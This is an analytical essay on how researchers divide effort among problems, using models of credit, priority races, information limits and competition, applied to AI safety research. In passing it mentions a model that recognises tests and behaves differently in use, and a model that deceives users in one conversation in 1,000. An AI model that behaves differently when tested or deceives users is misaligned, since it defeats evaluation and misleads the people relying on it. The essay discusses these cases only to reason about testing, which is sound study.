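Strevens's reason for favouring the priority rule may be weaker in alignment than in ordinary science. Two methods that catch different kinds of failure are like the two overlapping cures, because developers could use both and a second success would still be worth having. The rule draws extra researchers to the stronger programme, so it could leave too few on the other.

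Dividing researchers between approaches is less useful if the approaches are likely to fail together. In *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, the economists Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin argue that because research is uncertain, society generally benefits from keeping several projects going on any problem worth pursuing. They add that when similar scientists run projects with highly correlated risks, duplicated successes are to be expected. Such projects also tend to fail together. If two alignment methods both rely on a model behaving the same way in tests as in use, both could fail on a model that recognises tests.

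The models apply less directly to the split between safety and capability research. Kitcher distinguishes three questions: how to divide people within a field, how to divide them between fields, and how much of its resources society should devote to science. He thinks personal interests may also help spread scientists across fields, but warns that the difficulty of retraining could interfere. He does not model how scientists choose between fields.

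Extending the models to AI safety would require adding a measure of how much society values each result, because success functions measure only the chance of reaching a goal. Raising the chance of a better programming assistant by five percentage points is worth the same as raising the chance of a reliable way to oversee AI systems by five points only if society values the two results equally.

Credit would also have to follow that value, which the models assume but do not show. Suppose safety and capability research were equally valuable, each worth 1 − 0.7ⁿ to society with n people, but capability results earned twice as much credit. Credit would then follow the same two curves as in the ten-researcher example, with capability as the stronger approach. The best split for society would be five and five. Researchers credited for their marginal contributions would settle at six on capability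 and four on safety, and researchers who shared the credit equally within each field would settle at eight and two. Competition for credit, which helped in the chemists' example, would here draw people away from safety.

The models therefore give a reason to expect that some researchers will leave crowded alignment approaches for less crowded ones, but no reason to expect that enough people will work on safety overall. Kitcher did not think that self-interest would generally produce the right division of researchers. He wrote that the social structures of science grew out of the proposals of people with different aims, and that it would be "highly surprising" if they turned out to be optimal.

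## What goes wrong when researchers know little about the field

Kitcher's and Strevens's models assume that researchers know how many people work on each project and how much one more person would add. Muldoon and Weisberg tested both assumptions in simulations of hundreds of scientists, each of whom could know different things. When they weakened either assumption, scientists chose the wrong project, and in the worst cases nobody worked on the harder one.

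### Seeing only part of the field

The main simulation scatters 500 scientists over a 35 by 35 grid whose opposite edges join up. Distance on the grid represents how readily two scientists learn of each other's work. They choose between two projects that are equally valuable and have the same maximum chance of success, but the harder one needs more people to reach that maximum. Everyone starts on a random project. Then, in random order, each scientist counts the colleagues within view and joins the project to which one more person would add more. This round is repeated ten times. Scientists earn credit for their marginal contribution, as under Marge.

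When everyone can see the whole grid, the results match Strevens's. A small community works only on the easier project. As the community grows, a minority joins the harder project, and by the time it reaches 500, most people work on the harder project because it can use more of them. But if scientists see only colleagues within 12 units, most of them choose the easier project, and below 7 units nobody chooses the harder one. A scientist who sees 7 units in every direction sees about an eighth of the grid, and so knows of roughly 60 of the 500.

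A smaller example shows why this happens. Suppose 20 researchers work independently on two equally valuable problems. Each person on the easier problem has a 20% chance of solving it, and each person on the harder problem has a 10% chance. The best split is nine on the easier problem and eleven on the harder, which gives the group an 86.6% chance of solving the easier one and a 68.6% chance of solving the harder.

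Suppose that each of the 20 researchers knows of only three others and thinks the four of them are the whole field. Even if the other three all work on the easier problem, each researcher expects to add 10.2 percentage points by joining them and 10 by being the first to work on the harder problem. All 20 therefore choose the easier problem. That would be the right choice in a field of four, but in a field of 20 the last person to join adds only 0.3 points.

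These researchers could correct the mistake by treating the colleagues they know as a sample. Someone who knew that the field had 20 people, and saw that all three colleagues they knew worked on the easier problem, would guess that almost no one worked on the harder one. Muldoon and Weisberg doubt that real scientists can do this. People mostly hear about work similar to their own, so their sample is biased. They would also need to know the size of the field, but society memberships and conference attendance are poor guides to it.

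The simulated scientists are more naive than real ones because they never suspect that anyone exists beyond their view. The distances at which the division breaks down also depend on how crowded the grid is. The simulation is therefore better evidence for the direction of the error than for its size. The projects carry equal rewards, so scientists can drift to the easier one even when nothing else, such as being more pleasant or publishable, makes it more attractive.

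### Disagreeing about difficulty

In another set of simulations, everyone could see the whole field but had their own beliefs about how easy each project was, which were right on average. On Muldoon and Weisberg's scale, where a higher number means an easier project, the true values were 0.02 and 0.03. When beliefs had a standard deviation of 0.005, 1% of the 500 scientists ended up on the wrong project. The share rose to 2.5% at a standard deviation of 0.01 and 7% at 0.02, which is as large as the harder project's true value. Raising the easier project's value to 0.06 increased these shares to just over 2%, just over 4% and nearly 12%. In every case, too many scientists chose the easier project.

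With only 50 scientists, the error went the other way. About 17% of them moved from the easier project to the harder one, even when beliefs varied least. A likely explanation is that random mistakes push an uneven split towards half and half, so they mostly draw people away from the project where most belong. That is the harder project in a community of 500 and the easier one in a community of 50. If this explanation is right, disagreement about difficulty doesn't favour easy problems in general.

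Muldoon and Weisberg then combined the two kinds of ignorance, using a standard deviation of 0.01. As the scientists' view shrank from 24 units to 9, the division of labor became worse than either kind of ignorance alone would make it. As their view shrank further, from 9 units to 5, the division improved again. Scientists who saw few colleagues overestimated what they could add to the easier project, but some also underestimated the difficulty of the harder project and joined it, so the two mistakes partly cancelled out. Correcting only one mistake could therefore make the division worse, because scientists with a very narrow view might abandon the harder project if they all learned how hard it was.

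These results also weaken Strevens's case for the priority rule. When two projects are equally hard but one has a higher maximum chance of success, poorly informed scientists crowd into the more promising one. The priority rule gives them a further incentive to choose it. Muldoon and Weisberg argue that the combination could leave nobody on the less promising project.

### Searching for new approaches

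Researchers often have to discover which approaches are worth pursuing. *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) represents a research topic as a landscape of 101 by 101 squares. Each square is an approach, a combination of question, instruments, methods and background theory. The square's height represents how important the approach's findings would be, and similar approaches lie next to each other. Two hills rise from a plain of worthless approaches, and the scientists start on the plain without knowing where the hills are.

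Weisberg and Muldoon compared three kinds of scientist. Loners climb when they can and ignore everyone else. Followers move to a neighbouring square that someone has already visited if it is better than their own. Mavericks prefer squares that nobody has visited. A community of 400 mavericks visited 90% of the valuable squares within 200 rounds, while 400 followers got stuck after visiting 17%. Adding ten mavericks to the 400 followers raised the share visited to 28%. Weisberg and Muldoon concluded that mavericks stimulate followers. Since being a maverick probably takes more resources, they thought the best community would have many followers and a few mavericks.

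Programming errors produced much of this result. Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, inspected the code and found that followers would return to a square that was only as good as their current one. A follower alone on the plain would therefore step back and forth indefinitely. A different error made the loners stand still 98% of the time on the plain.

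With the errors corrected, 100 loners, who ignored their colleagues, visited 74% of the valuable squares in 500 rounds, while 100 mavericks visited 37% and 100 followers 23%. All three communities always found both summits, and the loners were usually quickest. Mavericks still explored more than followers, but they no longer outperformed loners. They also no longer prompted followers to explore more. A group of 100 followers visited 23% of the valuable squares alone and 21% when they shared the landscape with 50 mavericks, so the entire gain from adding mavericks came from the mavericks' own discoveries.

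Alexander and colleagues also question the assumption that the hills are smooth. On a smooth hill, approaches similar to a good one are also good, so learning from others helps. They also modelled landscapes where changing one part of an approach could unpredictably alter the value of the rest. There, scientists who copied each other's improvements did no better overall than those who worked alone. How scientists copy may matter too. In later models by Wu, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, copying someone who is doing better keeps several approaches in use for a while, whereas copying whoever is doing best can leave the group stuck on a mediocre one.

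A revised model still supports the idea that a community needs both adventurous and cautious researchers. In *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, Thoma (2015) objects that followers in Weisberg and Muldoon's model spend much of their time repeating work whose results they could read instead, and that the model's scientists cannot see or move beyond the next square. Thoma replaces followers with extractors, who do new work close to the best existing work, and mavericks with explorers, who do new work as far as possible from everyone else's.

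Extractors can benefit from explorers only if they hear about the explorers' work. When scientists could see and move only one square, all-explorer communities did best for most of the search. Once the range reached three squares, mixed communities did better than either kind alone. At a range of ten, adding explorers also made progress more reliable. After 150 rounds, the standard deviation between runs was 12.5 percentage points for extractors alone and 3.1 when explorers made up 40% of the community.

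At this range, each extractor found over four times as much value as each explorer, so a researcher who cared only about making discoveries would choose to be an extractor. Thoma suggests that prestige and grants for novel work may persuade some people to explore anyway. Progress slowed again when everyone could see and move across the entire landscape, apparently because extractors neglected the lower hill once someone had found the higher one.

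### When it helps to know less

In a 2007 model by the philosopher Kevin Zollman, knowing more about colleagues' results can also do harm. The model could represent a group of doctors choosing between an old drug, which they know works half the time, and a new one, which is slightly better but, as far as they know, might be slightly worse. Each doctor prescribes the drug that seems better, then learns from their own results and those of the doctors they are in contact with.

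Doctors can learn about the new drug only if someone prescribes it. If a run of unlucky results persuades them all to stop, they get no more evidence and never discover their mistake. When all the doctors are in contact, the same unlucky results can convince everyone at once. When they form a ring, in which each hears from only two others, some may keep prescribing the drug until better results come in. Zollman found that the ring reached the right answer more often but took longer.

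Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2017) reran the model with many more settings. Zollman had assumed that the new drug worked 50.1% of the time. With ten doctors each treating 1,000 patients per round, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points when the new drug worked 51% of the time, and disappeared at 52.5%.

The advantage also shrank in larger communities. With 100 doctors and Zollman's original success rates, fully connected communities found the better drug in 99.1% of runs and rings found it in 100%. But the rings took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the fully connected communities. Treating fewer patients per round increased the rings' advantage. Limited communication therefore helps only when the options are hard to tell apart, the community is small, and each round brings little evidence.

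Rosenstock and colleagues never found the ring to be less accurate in this model, but they describe related models in which it is. In one, people regularly try the option they think is worse, so they keep learning about it. In another, some participants want only to persuade the others, who can resist them more easily when communication is wide.

Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, now says that diversity matters little for easy problems but helps with difficult ones. In several laboratory experiments that support this, groups searching for good solutions sometimes did better when they had less information about each other. Zollman adds that exploring is a public good. The person who tries an option that may be inferior takes the risk, while everyone benefits from the result, so individuals may explore too little.

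Researchers can also be misled when they see what colleagues choose but not the evidence behind the choice. Zollman illustrates this with a bag of red and blue marbles. People take turns to draw three marbles in private and then announce which colour they think is more common. Suppose the first three people say red, and the fourth draws two blue marbles and one red. The first person must have drawn at least two red marbles, so at least half the marbles in those two draws are red. The other two announcements are further evidence for red, so the fourth person says red too. Everyone who follows may do the same, even if most of the marbles are blue. Researchers could make the same mistake if they infer from a topic's popularity that it is promising.

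Muldoon and Weisberg's results are compatible with Zollman's because they concern different kinds of knowledge. Knowing how many people work on each problem helps researchers spread out, while knowing everyone's early results can lead them all to give up on an approach too soon. A field could publish detailed counts of who works on what while some of its members continued with approaches that others had abandoned.

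### Which of these conditions hold in AI safety

AI safety researchers disagree about how hard their problems are, but the simulations are only weak evidence that this disagreement alone would push people towards easier problems. Among 500 scientists, disagreement misplaced fewer than 12%, and in the small community it put too many on the harder project. But the simulated scientists' beliefs were right on average, and they all knew each project's maximum chance of success. In alignment, people disagree about whether some methods could ever work on systems much more capable than today's. If most of them are wrong in the same direction, their errors will not cancel out.

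Slow or absent feedback is a greater concern, because it can leave researchers for years with little evidence about which method works best. Two of the conditions that make premature agreement likely in Zollman's model would then hold. If everyone abandons a method after a few disappointing results, nobody will produce the evidence that could show that it works.

People who seek out neglected approaches may not correct such a mistake. Alexander and colleagues point out that mavericks avoid squares that others have already visited. If the first visitor wrongly reports that a good approach is worthless, mavericks may stay away from it for a long time. Researchers could likewise avoid a good safety method because it failed one badly designed test.

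Researchers outside frontier labs can't see the labs' unpublished work. If a lab has 30 people secretly working on a problem, an outsider will overestimate what one more person could add. In Muldoon and Weisberg's simulation, scientists are equally likely to overlook colleagues on either project, and the error favours the easier one. But labs choose what to keep private, so the direction of the error depends on what they withhold. If they mostly withhold safety work that also improves their products, outsiders will duplicate that work, but if they withhold work on the hardest problems, outsiders may crowd into those instead.

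Labs seem to keep capability research private more often than safety research, so secrecy may distort the choice between the two fields more than the choice among safety problems. Someone choosing between the fields could easily underestimate how crowded capability research is.

The safety community is small, which should help people keep track of each other, at least within close-knit topics. But in Zollman's model, a small community is also more likely to agree prematurely.

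The field may already be too large for researchers to know it through personal acquaintance alone. Most safety papers at the main 2026 conferences had no detectable connection to any tracked safety organisation or funder. Rapid growth also makes people's picture of the field out of date. Going by the 2025 headcount, someone who still pictures technical safety research as it was in 2022 may make choices suited to a field half the size, and so put too little effort into problems that need many people.

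Public headcounts and classifications of papers can correct some of this by giving researchers an estimate of the field's size, which Muldoon and Weisberg thought researchers had no good way to obtain. In the example with 20 researchers, anyone who knew the true total could infer that almost nobody was working on the harder problem. But these counts are incomplete, and if many of the people they miss work on popular problems, those problems will look less crowded than they are and attract still more researchers.

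## How rewards for being first work in practice

Strevens's case for the priority rule assumes that whoever makes a discovery second gets no credit. This is hard to test, because rival teams rarely work on exactly the same problem and losing teams often drop the work without publishing. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, avoided both problems by studying structural biology, whose researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins.

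### How much the losers forgo

Before publishing a protein's structure, most journals require researchers to upload it to a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. The archive keeps the structure hidden until publication, usually for two to six months. If two teams upload the same or a very similar protein before either structure becomes public, both finished the work without seeing the other's result. Hill and Stein call this a race, and the first structure to become public wins. They found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of the projects in their sample. The archive also contains structures that never led to a paper, so Hill and Stein could follow losing projects that teams abandoned.

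Most losing teams still published. Of the winning projects, 88% became papers, and losing lowered that chance by only 2.6 percentage points. Losing also lowered the chance of appearing in a top-ten journal by 6 points, from 32%. Losing papers received 21% fewer citations than winning papers over five years, or 44% of the two papers' combined total. Winners were slightly more likely to come from highly ranked universities, but adjusting for such differences hardly changed the results.

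Losing papers receive fewer citations mostly because they appear in less prestigious journals, since the top journals rarely accept a paper whose rival is already out. When both papers appeared in ranked journals, the losing paper received 16% fewer citations, but the gap shrank to 4% once Hill and Stein controlled for the journal. Papers that lost by less than a month received as many citations as the winners, while those that lost by eight months received about half as many, although some of the slowest papers may also have been weaker. Scientists who lost a race also received 20% fewer citations on average for their later work, and those early in their careers received 34% fewer.

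Credit in this field is therefore far from winner-takes-all. If a group that finishes second loses 21% of its credit instead of all of it, the priority rule's extra incentive to join the stronger programme is about a fifth as strong as in Strevens's argument. This weaker incentive may even be an improvement when a second discovery still has some value, as with Strevens's two overlapping cures.

But researchers choose projects based on how much they expect to lose if a rival publishes first. The 822 structural biologists who answered Hill and Stein's survey expected a paper beaten to publication to get 59% fewer citations. They also put the chance of being beaten while their own paper was under review at 27%, when the actual figure was about 3%. Only 9% of those invited replied, and people worried about being beaten may have been more likely to answer. Still, scientists with these beliefs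 would behave more like those in Strevens's model than the true figures suggest.

### What hurry does to quality

Hill and Stein (2025) examined how competition affects the work itself in a second paper, *Race to the Bottom*. In their model, scientists decide how much to invest in starting a project and then how long to work on it before publishing. Extra time improves the result but gives rivals a chance to publish first. Projects that promise the most credit attract the most people, who then hurry the most. The model therefore predicts that scientists do their worst work on the most important problems.

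To test this, Hill and Stein estimated how promising each protein looked before anyone had solved its structure. They used facts available in advance, such as the protein's type, its source organism and the number of earlier papers about it, to predict how highly cited its paper would be. These predictions explained about 18% of the variation in citation rank, so they are a rough measure. Quality was easier to assess, because the archive records how sharp the experimental data are and how well each proposed structure fits them.

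Proteins at the 90th percentile of potential were over 60% more likely to be the subject of a race than those at the 10th. Teams finished work on them about two and a half months sooner, and the quality of the work was 0.7 standard deviations lower. Quality was lower for more promising projects even within a single laboratory, so a preference for popular topics among careless scientists can't be the whole explanation.

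Promising proteins might be harder to solve. To separate difficulty from competition, Hill and Stein looked at structural genomics groups, which are publicly funded to solve a wide variety of proteins and care less about being first. These groups published papers on 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other researchers. Both kinds of team did equally good work on unpromising proteins, but the other researchers did worse on promising ones. If difficulty affects both kinds of team equally, competition lowered quality by about 0.4 standard deviations. This may be an underestimate, since structural genomics groups probably compete a little too. Their proteins were smaller on average, but adjusting for size made little difference.

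In a survey experiment, Hill and Stein asked structural biologists to imagine a project with some preliminary results. Those who read that a rival was probably doing the same work said they would submit after 11 months, compared with 17 for those who read that they were probably alone. The first group also planned slightly fewer checks. Researchers in other fields, from ecology to social psychology, mostly responded similarly. But a project's promise had a stronger effect on expected competition in structural biology than in other fields, so important projects in those fields may suffer less.

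Other teams eventually recovered about three quarters of the lost quality by solving the same proteins again, though the first improvement took 3.1 years on average. A better structure usually requires a new experiment, and Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. The lower end is more credible because the top figure counts every repeated structure, including those no better than the original.

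### Smaller samples

In fields that rely on statistical tests, hurried researchers can save time by collecting less data. Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan (2021), in *Competition for priority harms the reliability of science, but reforms can help*, simulated scientists who compete to be first with a statistically significant result. They explain in a conference summary, *Competition for priority and the cultural evolution of research strategies*, that a larger sample makes a real effect easier to detect, but collecting it gives rivals more time to publish. In the simulation, research habits become more common when they earn more credit. Rewarding scientists for being first leads the population to use smaller samples and makes its findings less reliable.

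Suppose two teams test the same treatment, which has a medium-sized effect (half a standard deviation), and recruit people equally fast. The careful team puts 64 people in each of its two groups and has an 80% chance of detecting the effect. The hasty team stops at 25 per group and has a 41% chance. If only the first discovery earns credit, the careful team's chance of earning it falls from 80% to 47%, because the hasty team will often have found the effect already. By the time the careful team finishes, the hasty team has moved on to another question. But the hasty team's positive results are less reliable. If one in five of the treatments that such teams test works, and 5% of the useless ones appear to work by chance, a third of the hasty team's positive results are false, compared with a fifth of the careful team's.

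Tiokhin and colleagues found that two changes reduce the harm. One is scoop protection, which gives more credit for second discoveries. The journal PLOS Biology, for example, considers papers that confirm or extend a recently published study. If coming second earned 79% as much credit as coming first, as it does for citations in the protein races, the careful team could expect 73% of the credit for a first discovery instead of 47%.

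The other change is to make each study take longer to set up. If setup took as long as recruiting 100 people per group, stopping at 25 people per group instead of 64 would save only about a quarter of the total time, compared with three fifths when setup takes no time. The simulation is better evidence for the direction of these effects than for their size in any real field. In Biocompare's *Scoop Protection Helps Ensure Reliability of Science*, Tiokhin calls scoop protection helpful but "no panacea".

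### Reputation can outweigh priority

Rubin and Schneider give another example of the first discoverer missing out on credit: the economist Thomas Schelling's checkerboard model of how neighbourhoods become segregated. James Sakoda had published a more general model in the previous issue of the same journal, based on dissertation work from twenty years earlier. Schelling later presented the ideas in a book for a much wider audience, and the model now bears his name.

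The protein races show a similar pattern on a larger scale. When a team with a strong reputation beat a lesser-known one, it received 65% of the pair's citations. When the lesser-known team won, it received only 46%. If the effects of reputation and priority add up, being first raised a team's share by about 5.5 percentage points above an even split, and having the better reputation raised it by about 9.5. Hill and Stein suggest that busy readers use reputation as a guide to quality, whereas Rubin and Schneider's explanation is social networks.

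Either way, a little-known team has reason to avoid problems that famous teams are working on. This could usefully spread researchers across more problems, but it could also leave an important problem to a few prominent groups, with no independent team checking their results.

### Preprints, AI and the STOC rules

In Hill and Stein's survey, 80% of structural biologists said they rarely or never share a paper before a journal publishes it. Machine learning researchers usually post a preprint as soon as they finish, so rivals find out about each other sooner and can change course. Structural biologists also change course when they learn early enough that a rival has beaten them. Teams that were still working when a rival's structure came out took 1.4 years longer than teams that had already uploaded theirs, and tended to add more proteins or study what the protein does.

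A second paper also adds more in machine learning, because two teams with the same question will often use different models and methods, whereas a protein has one correct structure. Both differences suggest that losing a race does less harm to a machine learning team. But a preprint can establish who was first, so the race may end before any reviewer has seen the work, which rewards speed even more.

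AI reduces the work needed to produce a paper. According to *Explaining the New Policies*, a document from the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading computer science conference, people can now use AI to solve important open problems without understanding them. Submissions to the machine learning conference ICLR rose from 20,000 for 2026 to 60,000 for 2027. In Tiokhin and colleagues' model, reducing the work that a study requires regardless of its size would push researchers further towards quick, small studies.

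For its 2027 conference, STOC limits each author to five submissions. It makes the papers public under their authors' names and requires a video for each, in which an author explains the work. In its *Author Video Instructions*, STOC asks for 20 to 30 minutes, presented by a person rather than an AI, and allows reviewers to reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. Authors may use AI for the research and writing if they disclose it.

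Under these rules, an author with ten results has to pick the best five. The video requirement adds the same work to a minor paper as to a major one, and it makes credit depend partly on understanding a result as well as on getting it first. The committee also hopes that public posting will discourage unfinished drafts. However, showing reviewers the authors' names could increase the advantage of a good reputation, and none of the rules protects an author whose rival publishes first.

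STOC calls the rules experiments, and the early evidence is limited. Just after the submission deadline, STOC's public list contained 1,665 papers, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years and more than the 1,200 to 1,600 the committee had thought reasonable to expect. The number might have been higher without the limit. The list also predates the video deadline, after which STOC treats any paper without a video as withdrawn.

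FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, has made a milder change. Jacobs, Gama and colleagues (2026) announced in *Preparing for FAccT 2027* that authors may now use AI to write text, which the previous year's rules prohibited, as long as they disclose it and take full responsibility. Disclosure adds almost no work to a paper, so it is unlikely to slow anyone down.

### Hurried safety results

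Hill and Stein expect races between researchers to lower quality where researchers agree on which projects are promising, where coming second loses them a lot, and where more time reliably improves the work. Some safety research probably fits. When a company releases a new model, many teams can see that the first to demonstrate a serious flaw will get attention, and extra weeks would allow more thorough tests. Theoretical work fits less well, because people disagree about which ideas are promising.

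If ten more researchers join a topic where several teams are already racing, they add their own work but also pressure everyone else to finish sooner. Their marginal contribution could therefore be smaller than ten researchers would normally make, and they might do more good on a safety problem where nobody is racing.

Rushing is especially risky when a team claims that a method works. Other people can quickly check a claim that a prompt makes a model misbehave, but the reliability of a claim that a model is safe depends on how hard someone looked for failures. Suppose a model deceives its user in one conversation in 1,000. A team that tests 300 conversations has a 74% chance of seeing no deception, while a team that tests 3,000 has a 5% chance. In Tiokhin and colleagues' model, scientists with small samples at least miss some discoveries, which gives them an incentive to collect more data.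 A team that hopes to report no failures lacks that incentive, because a smaller test is quicker and more likely to find none.

Corrections in AI safety may also come too late. The average wait of 3.1 years for a better protein structure is expensive but tolerable. In that time, developers could build several generations of AI systems on a mistaken safety result. Teams whose jobs don't depend on publishing first, like the structural genomics groups, could help by repeating important safety tests soon after publication.

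Early results can still be valuable, particularly if dangerous systems may arrive soon. Hill and Stein point out that hurried work does little harm when others can easily add to it. In 1960 the ornithologist Charles Sibley published a survey of egg proteins from over 700 bird species. If Sibley had stopped at 350 for fear of a rival, someone else could have added the rest without repeating his work. Similarly, if a safety team releases its code and test conversations rather than only a score, others can extend its 300 tests to 3,000 without starting again.

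## Why credit and profit can fall short of the value of safety work

Researchers can divide themselves badly among problems even when they never hurry and know exactly what everyone else is doing. Too many may choose the most rewarding problem, or a problem may earn less credit and profit than it is worth to society. A game devised by the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Sigal Oren helps to separate the losses from these two causes.

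### Two researchers and two problems

*Incentives in Choosing Academic Research Projects* (Carmon, Fosli and Gruver, 2018) describes a game in which each researcher picks one problem and has some chance of solving it that doesn't depend on what the others do. A problem's importance is the value society gains if at least one researcher solves it. Society gains that value only once, even if several researchers solve the problem. Everyone who solves it gets an equal share of the credit, which adds up to the problem's importance.

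Suppose there are two researchers, each sure to solve whatever they work on, and two problems worth 1 and 0.49. If both work on the first problem, each gets 0.5. Either would get only 0.49 by switching, so neither switches. Society gains 1, but would gain 1.49 if one researcher worked on each problem.

Kleinberg and Oren proved that crowding can't cause a much larger loss than this. With n equally able researchers, the best possible total is at most 2 − 1/n times what credit-seekers produce. For two researchers the limit is 1.5, which the example nearly reaches. For ten it is 1.9. If the ten faced one problem worth 1 and nine worth 0.099 each, they would all work on the first, because a tenth of its credit is 0.1, and society would gain 1 instead of 1.89. When researchers differ in ability, the limit is 2.

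Kleinberg and Oren also showed that deliberately skewing credit can restore the best division. One method is to give some problems more credit than their importance justifies. In the two-researcher example, raising the second problem's credit from 0.49 to 0.51 makes one researcher switch. The other is to share credit unequally. If a famous researcher took 90% of the credit whenever both solved the same problem, the other would get 0.1 on the first problem and leave for the second. The bias towards well-known teams in the protein races could therefore do some good, though it is unfair. Setting the right bonuses is harder in practice, because someone has to know every problem's importance and every researcher's chances.

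The limit on the loss depends on rivals reducing each other's credit. Carmon and colleagues point out that two groups with the same result rarely get just half the usual credit each, because people who cite one paper tend to cite the other too. If everyone who solved a problem got full credit, they would all choose whichever problem offered slightly more, and the loss could grow without limit as the community grew. Even if sharing reduced each researcher's credit by 10%, both researchers in the example would stay on the first problem when the second was worth 0.89. The scoop protection that Tiokhin and colleagues recommend could therefore make studies more reliable but also weaken one reason for researchers to spread out across problems.

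Fear of rivals has the opposite effect. Carmon and colleagues added a penalty for researchers whose problem someone else solves, to represent wasted work and disappointment. With equally able researchers and a suitable penalty, the worst-case ratio fell from nearly 2 to below 1.5. Structural biologists overestimate how often rivals beat them and how much it harms them. This may make them rush their work, but it may also lead some of them to choose less crowded problems.

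### When credit differs from value

Suppose that the second problem is worth 3 to society but still earns only 0.49 in credit. Both researchers stay on the first problem, so society gains 1 when it could have gained 4. Kleinberg and Oren's limit no longer applies, because it assumes that a problem's credit matches its importance. If the second problem were worth 30, the researchers would make the same choice and the loss would be ten times as large.

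If the second problem earned its full 3 in credit, both researchers would move to it, since half of 3 is more than 1. Society would then gain 3 in total, so 2 of the 3 units lost come from under-crediting and 1 from crowding.

This problem therefore needs less than full credit. Any credit between 0.5 and 2 would put one researcher on each problem, which is the best division. A safety problem can earn much less than its value and still attract the researchers it needs.

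Spillovers pull people away from safety only if safety researchers capture a smaller fraction of their work's value than capability researchers do. Halving the credit for both problems in the example would change nobody's choice. *On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021) cites an estimate that innovations return about twice as much to society as to the innovators. This is an average over many kinds of innovation, so people who improve AI capabilities probably miss out on much of the value of their work too.

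There are good reasons to think that credit and profit often fall short of the value of safety work. A company can charge for a better programming assistant, but not for protecting people who never use its products. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this a market failure because many harms from AI fall on third parties, so companies may invest too little in preventing them. If a company publishes a safety method, its rivals' customers benefit too. Researchers may also get more credit for capability research than it is worth to society if it makes a catastrophe more likely.

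Success in preventing disasters is also hard to see, whereas researchers can show in an afternoon that a method raises a model's score on a programming test. Suppose a new safety method cuts the yearly chance of a serious accident from 2% to 1%. The chance of ten years without an accident would then rise from 82% to 90%. Ten quiet years would be very weak evidence that the method worked, so colleagues would have little basis for crediting its inventors.

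### Work that takes a long time

The best evidence that private rewards lead to too little slow research comes from cancer drugs. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) uses the fact that trials of treatments for late-stage cancer finish sooner than trials of early-stage treatments or prevention. Late-stage patients usually die sooner, so researchers learn sooner whether a drug extends their lives. Companies invest more in the drugs with quick trials, as Williams explains in Manufacturing Chemist's *Pharma companies 'underinvest' in long-term cancer research, study finds*.

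Budish and colleagues consider two reasons why companies may neglect drugs that need long trials. Companies may give less weight to distant profits than society should. Patents also last for a fixed time, and companies usually file for them before the trials. If a patent runs for 20 years from filing and nothing else causes delay, a three-year trial leaves 17 years of protected sales, while a 12-year trial leaves 8. Companies may therefore neglect a drug that would save many lives.

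Few safety researchers depend on patents, so only the first cause carries over directly. But a doctoral student has a few years to produce a thesis, and a researcher on a two-year contract needs results before applying for the next job. Such deadlines could steer people away from slow safety problems in much the same way. They would also discourage slow capability research, so they would change the mix of work in both fields but reduce the amount of safety work only if slow problems make up a larger share of safety research than of capability research.

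One remedy Budish and colleagues analyse is approving drugs based on earlier signs than survival. Safety tests similarly let researchers show progress before anyone has built the most concerning systems. However, a poor measure, such as R-Judge's headline score, would reward the wrong work.

Competition can also favour quick work when companies capture its full value. *The direction of innovation* (Bryan and Lemus, 2017) shows that firms race towards easy projects of lower value, and also choose difficult ones if they can keep more of the benefit. *R&D Competition and the Direction of Innovation* (Bryan, Lemus and Marshall, 2022) gives the example of a vaccine worth 10 and a drug worth 6. Whichever comes second is worth half as much, because fewer people still need it. Finding the vaccine first therefore yields a total of 13, compared with 11 for finding the drug first.

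Suppose the drug is twice as quick to find and the firms don't mind waiting. With two firms, each expects 6.5 if both start with the vaccine, and would expect about 6.2 if it switched to the drug. With four firms, each expects 3.25 if all start with the vaccine, and would expect 3.35 if it switched. The drug becomes more attractive because a firm with many rivals is unlikely to win the second race, so it has more reason to win something quickly.

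Bryan and colleagues estimated the size of this effect from the projects that companies chose in the first half of 2020, mostly before governments began to subsidise Covid-19 vaccines heavily. They calculate that 74% more firms would have worked on vaccines if a planner had assigned firms to projects, and that 10.2% of that gap would have remained if companies had earned the full social value of their inventions. Racing therefore explains a small part of the gap, and most of it arose because vaccine makers could not capture most of the benefit. These figures depend on the model's assumptions about what each company could have achieved on other projects.

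If AI safety is similar, rapid growth could worsen its mix of topics. A filter that blocks a known attack is quick to build, and once it exists, a deeper fix looks less urgent. As more teams enter, each has more reason to build the filter. Bryan and Lemus warn that ordinary prizes may not correct this, because a prize for whatever people discover does not depend on the better projects they passed over.

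Hopenhayn and Squintani find that researchers crowd into whichever areas offer the highest return per researcher. Suppose one researcher has a 50% chance of solving a problem and two have a 75% chance. Putting both on the more valuable of two problems is best only if the other is worth less than half as much. But if they share the reward, both will choose the more valuable problem whenever the other is worth less than three quarters as much. This crowding can leave safety with too few researchers, but safety could attract too many if it became the best-rewarded area of AI.

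Their model also implies that a planner would hurry less than competing researchers do, because a valuable problem that nobody solves today can usually be solved later. That reasoning may not apply to safety, because a method for controlling dangerous AI systems loses much of its value if it arrives after the systems do.

### Races between AI companies

Companies decide how many safety researchers to hire and how much time to give them before a release, so competition between them also affects what researchers can choose. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes an early model of such a race, which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016. In the model, each firm chooses how much safety to build in, and more safety slows it down, which lowers its score. The firm with the highest score wins, but if its system causes a disaster, every firm gets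 nothing.

Suppose that a firm's safety level is its chance of avoiding disaster, that each unit of safety reduces its progress by one unit, and that the leading firm is 0.2 units ahead. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, a rival could overtake it by choosing slightly less than 0.3. A rival that gets nothing from losing would do so, since any chance of a safe win is better than none. The leader can therefore stay ahead only with a safety level of 0.2 or less, which means at least an 80% chance of disaster. If the rival values a safe defeat half as much as a safe win, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.4. If neither firm starts ahead, they undercut each other until both safety levels reach zero.

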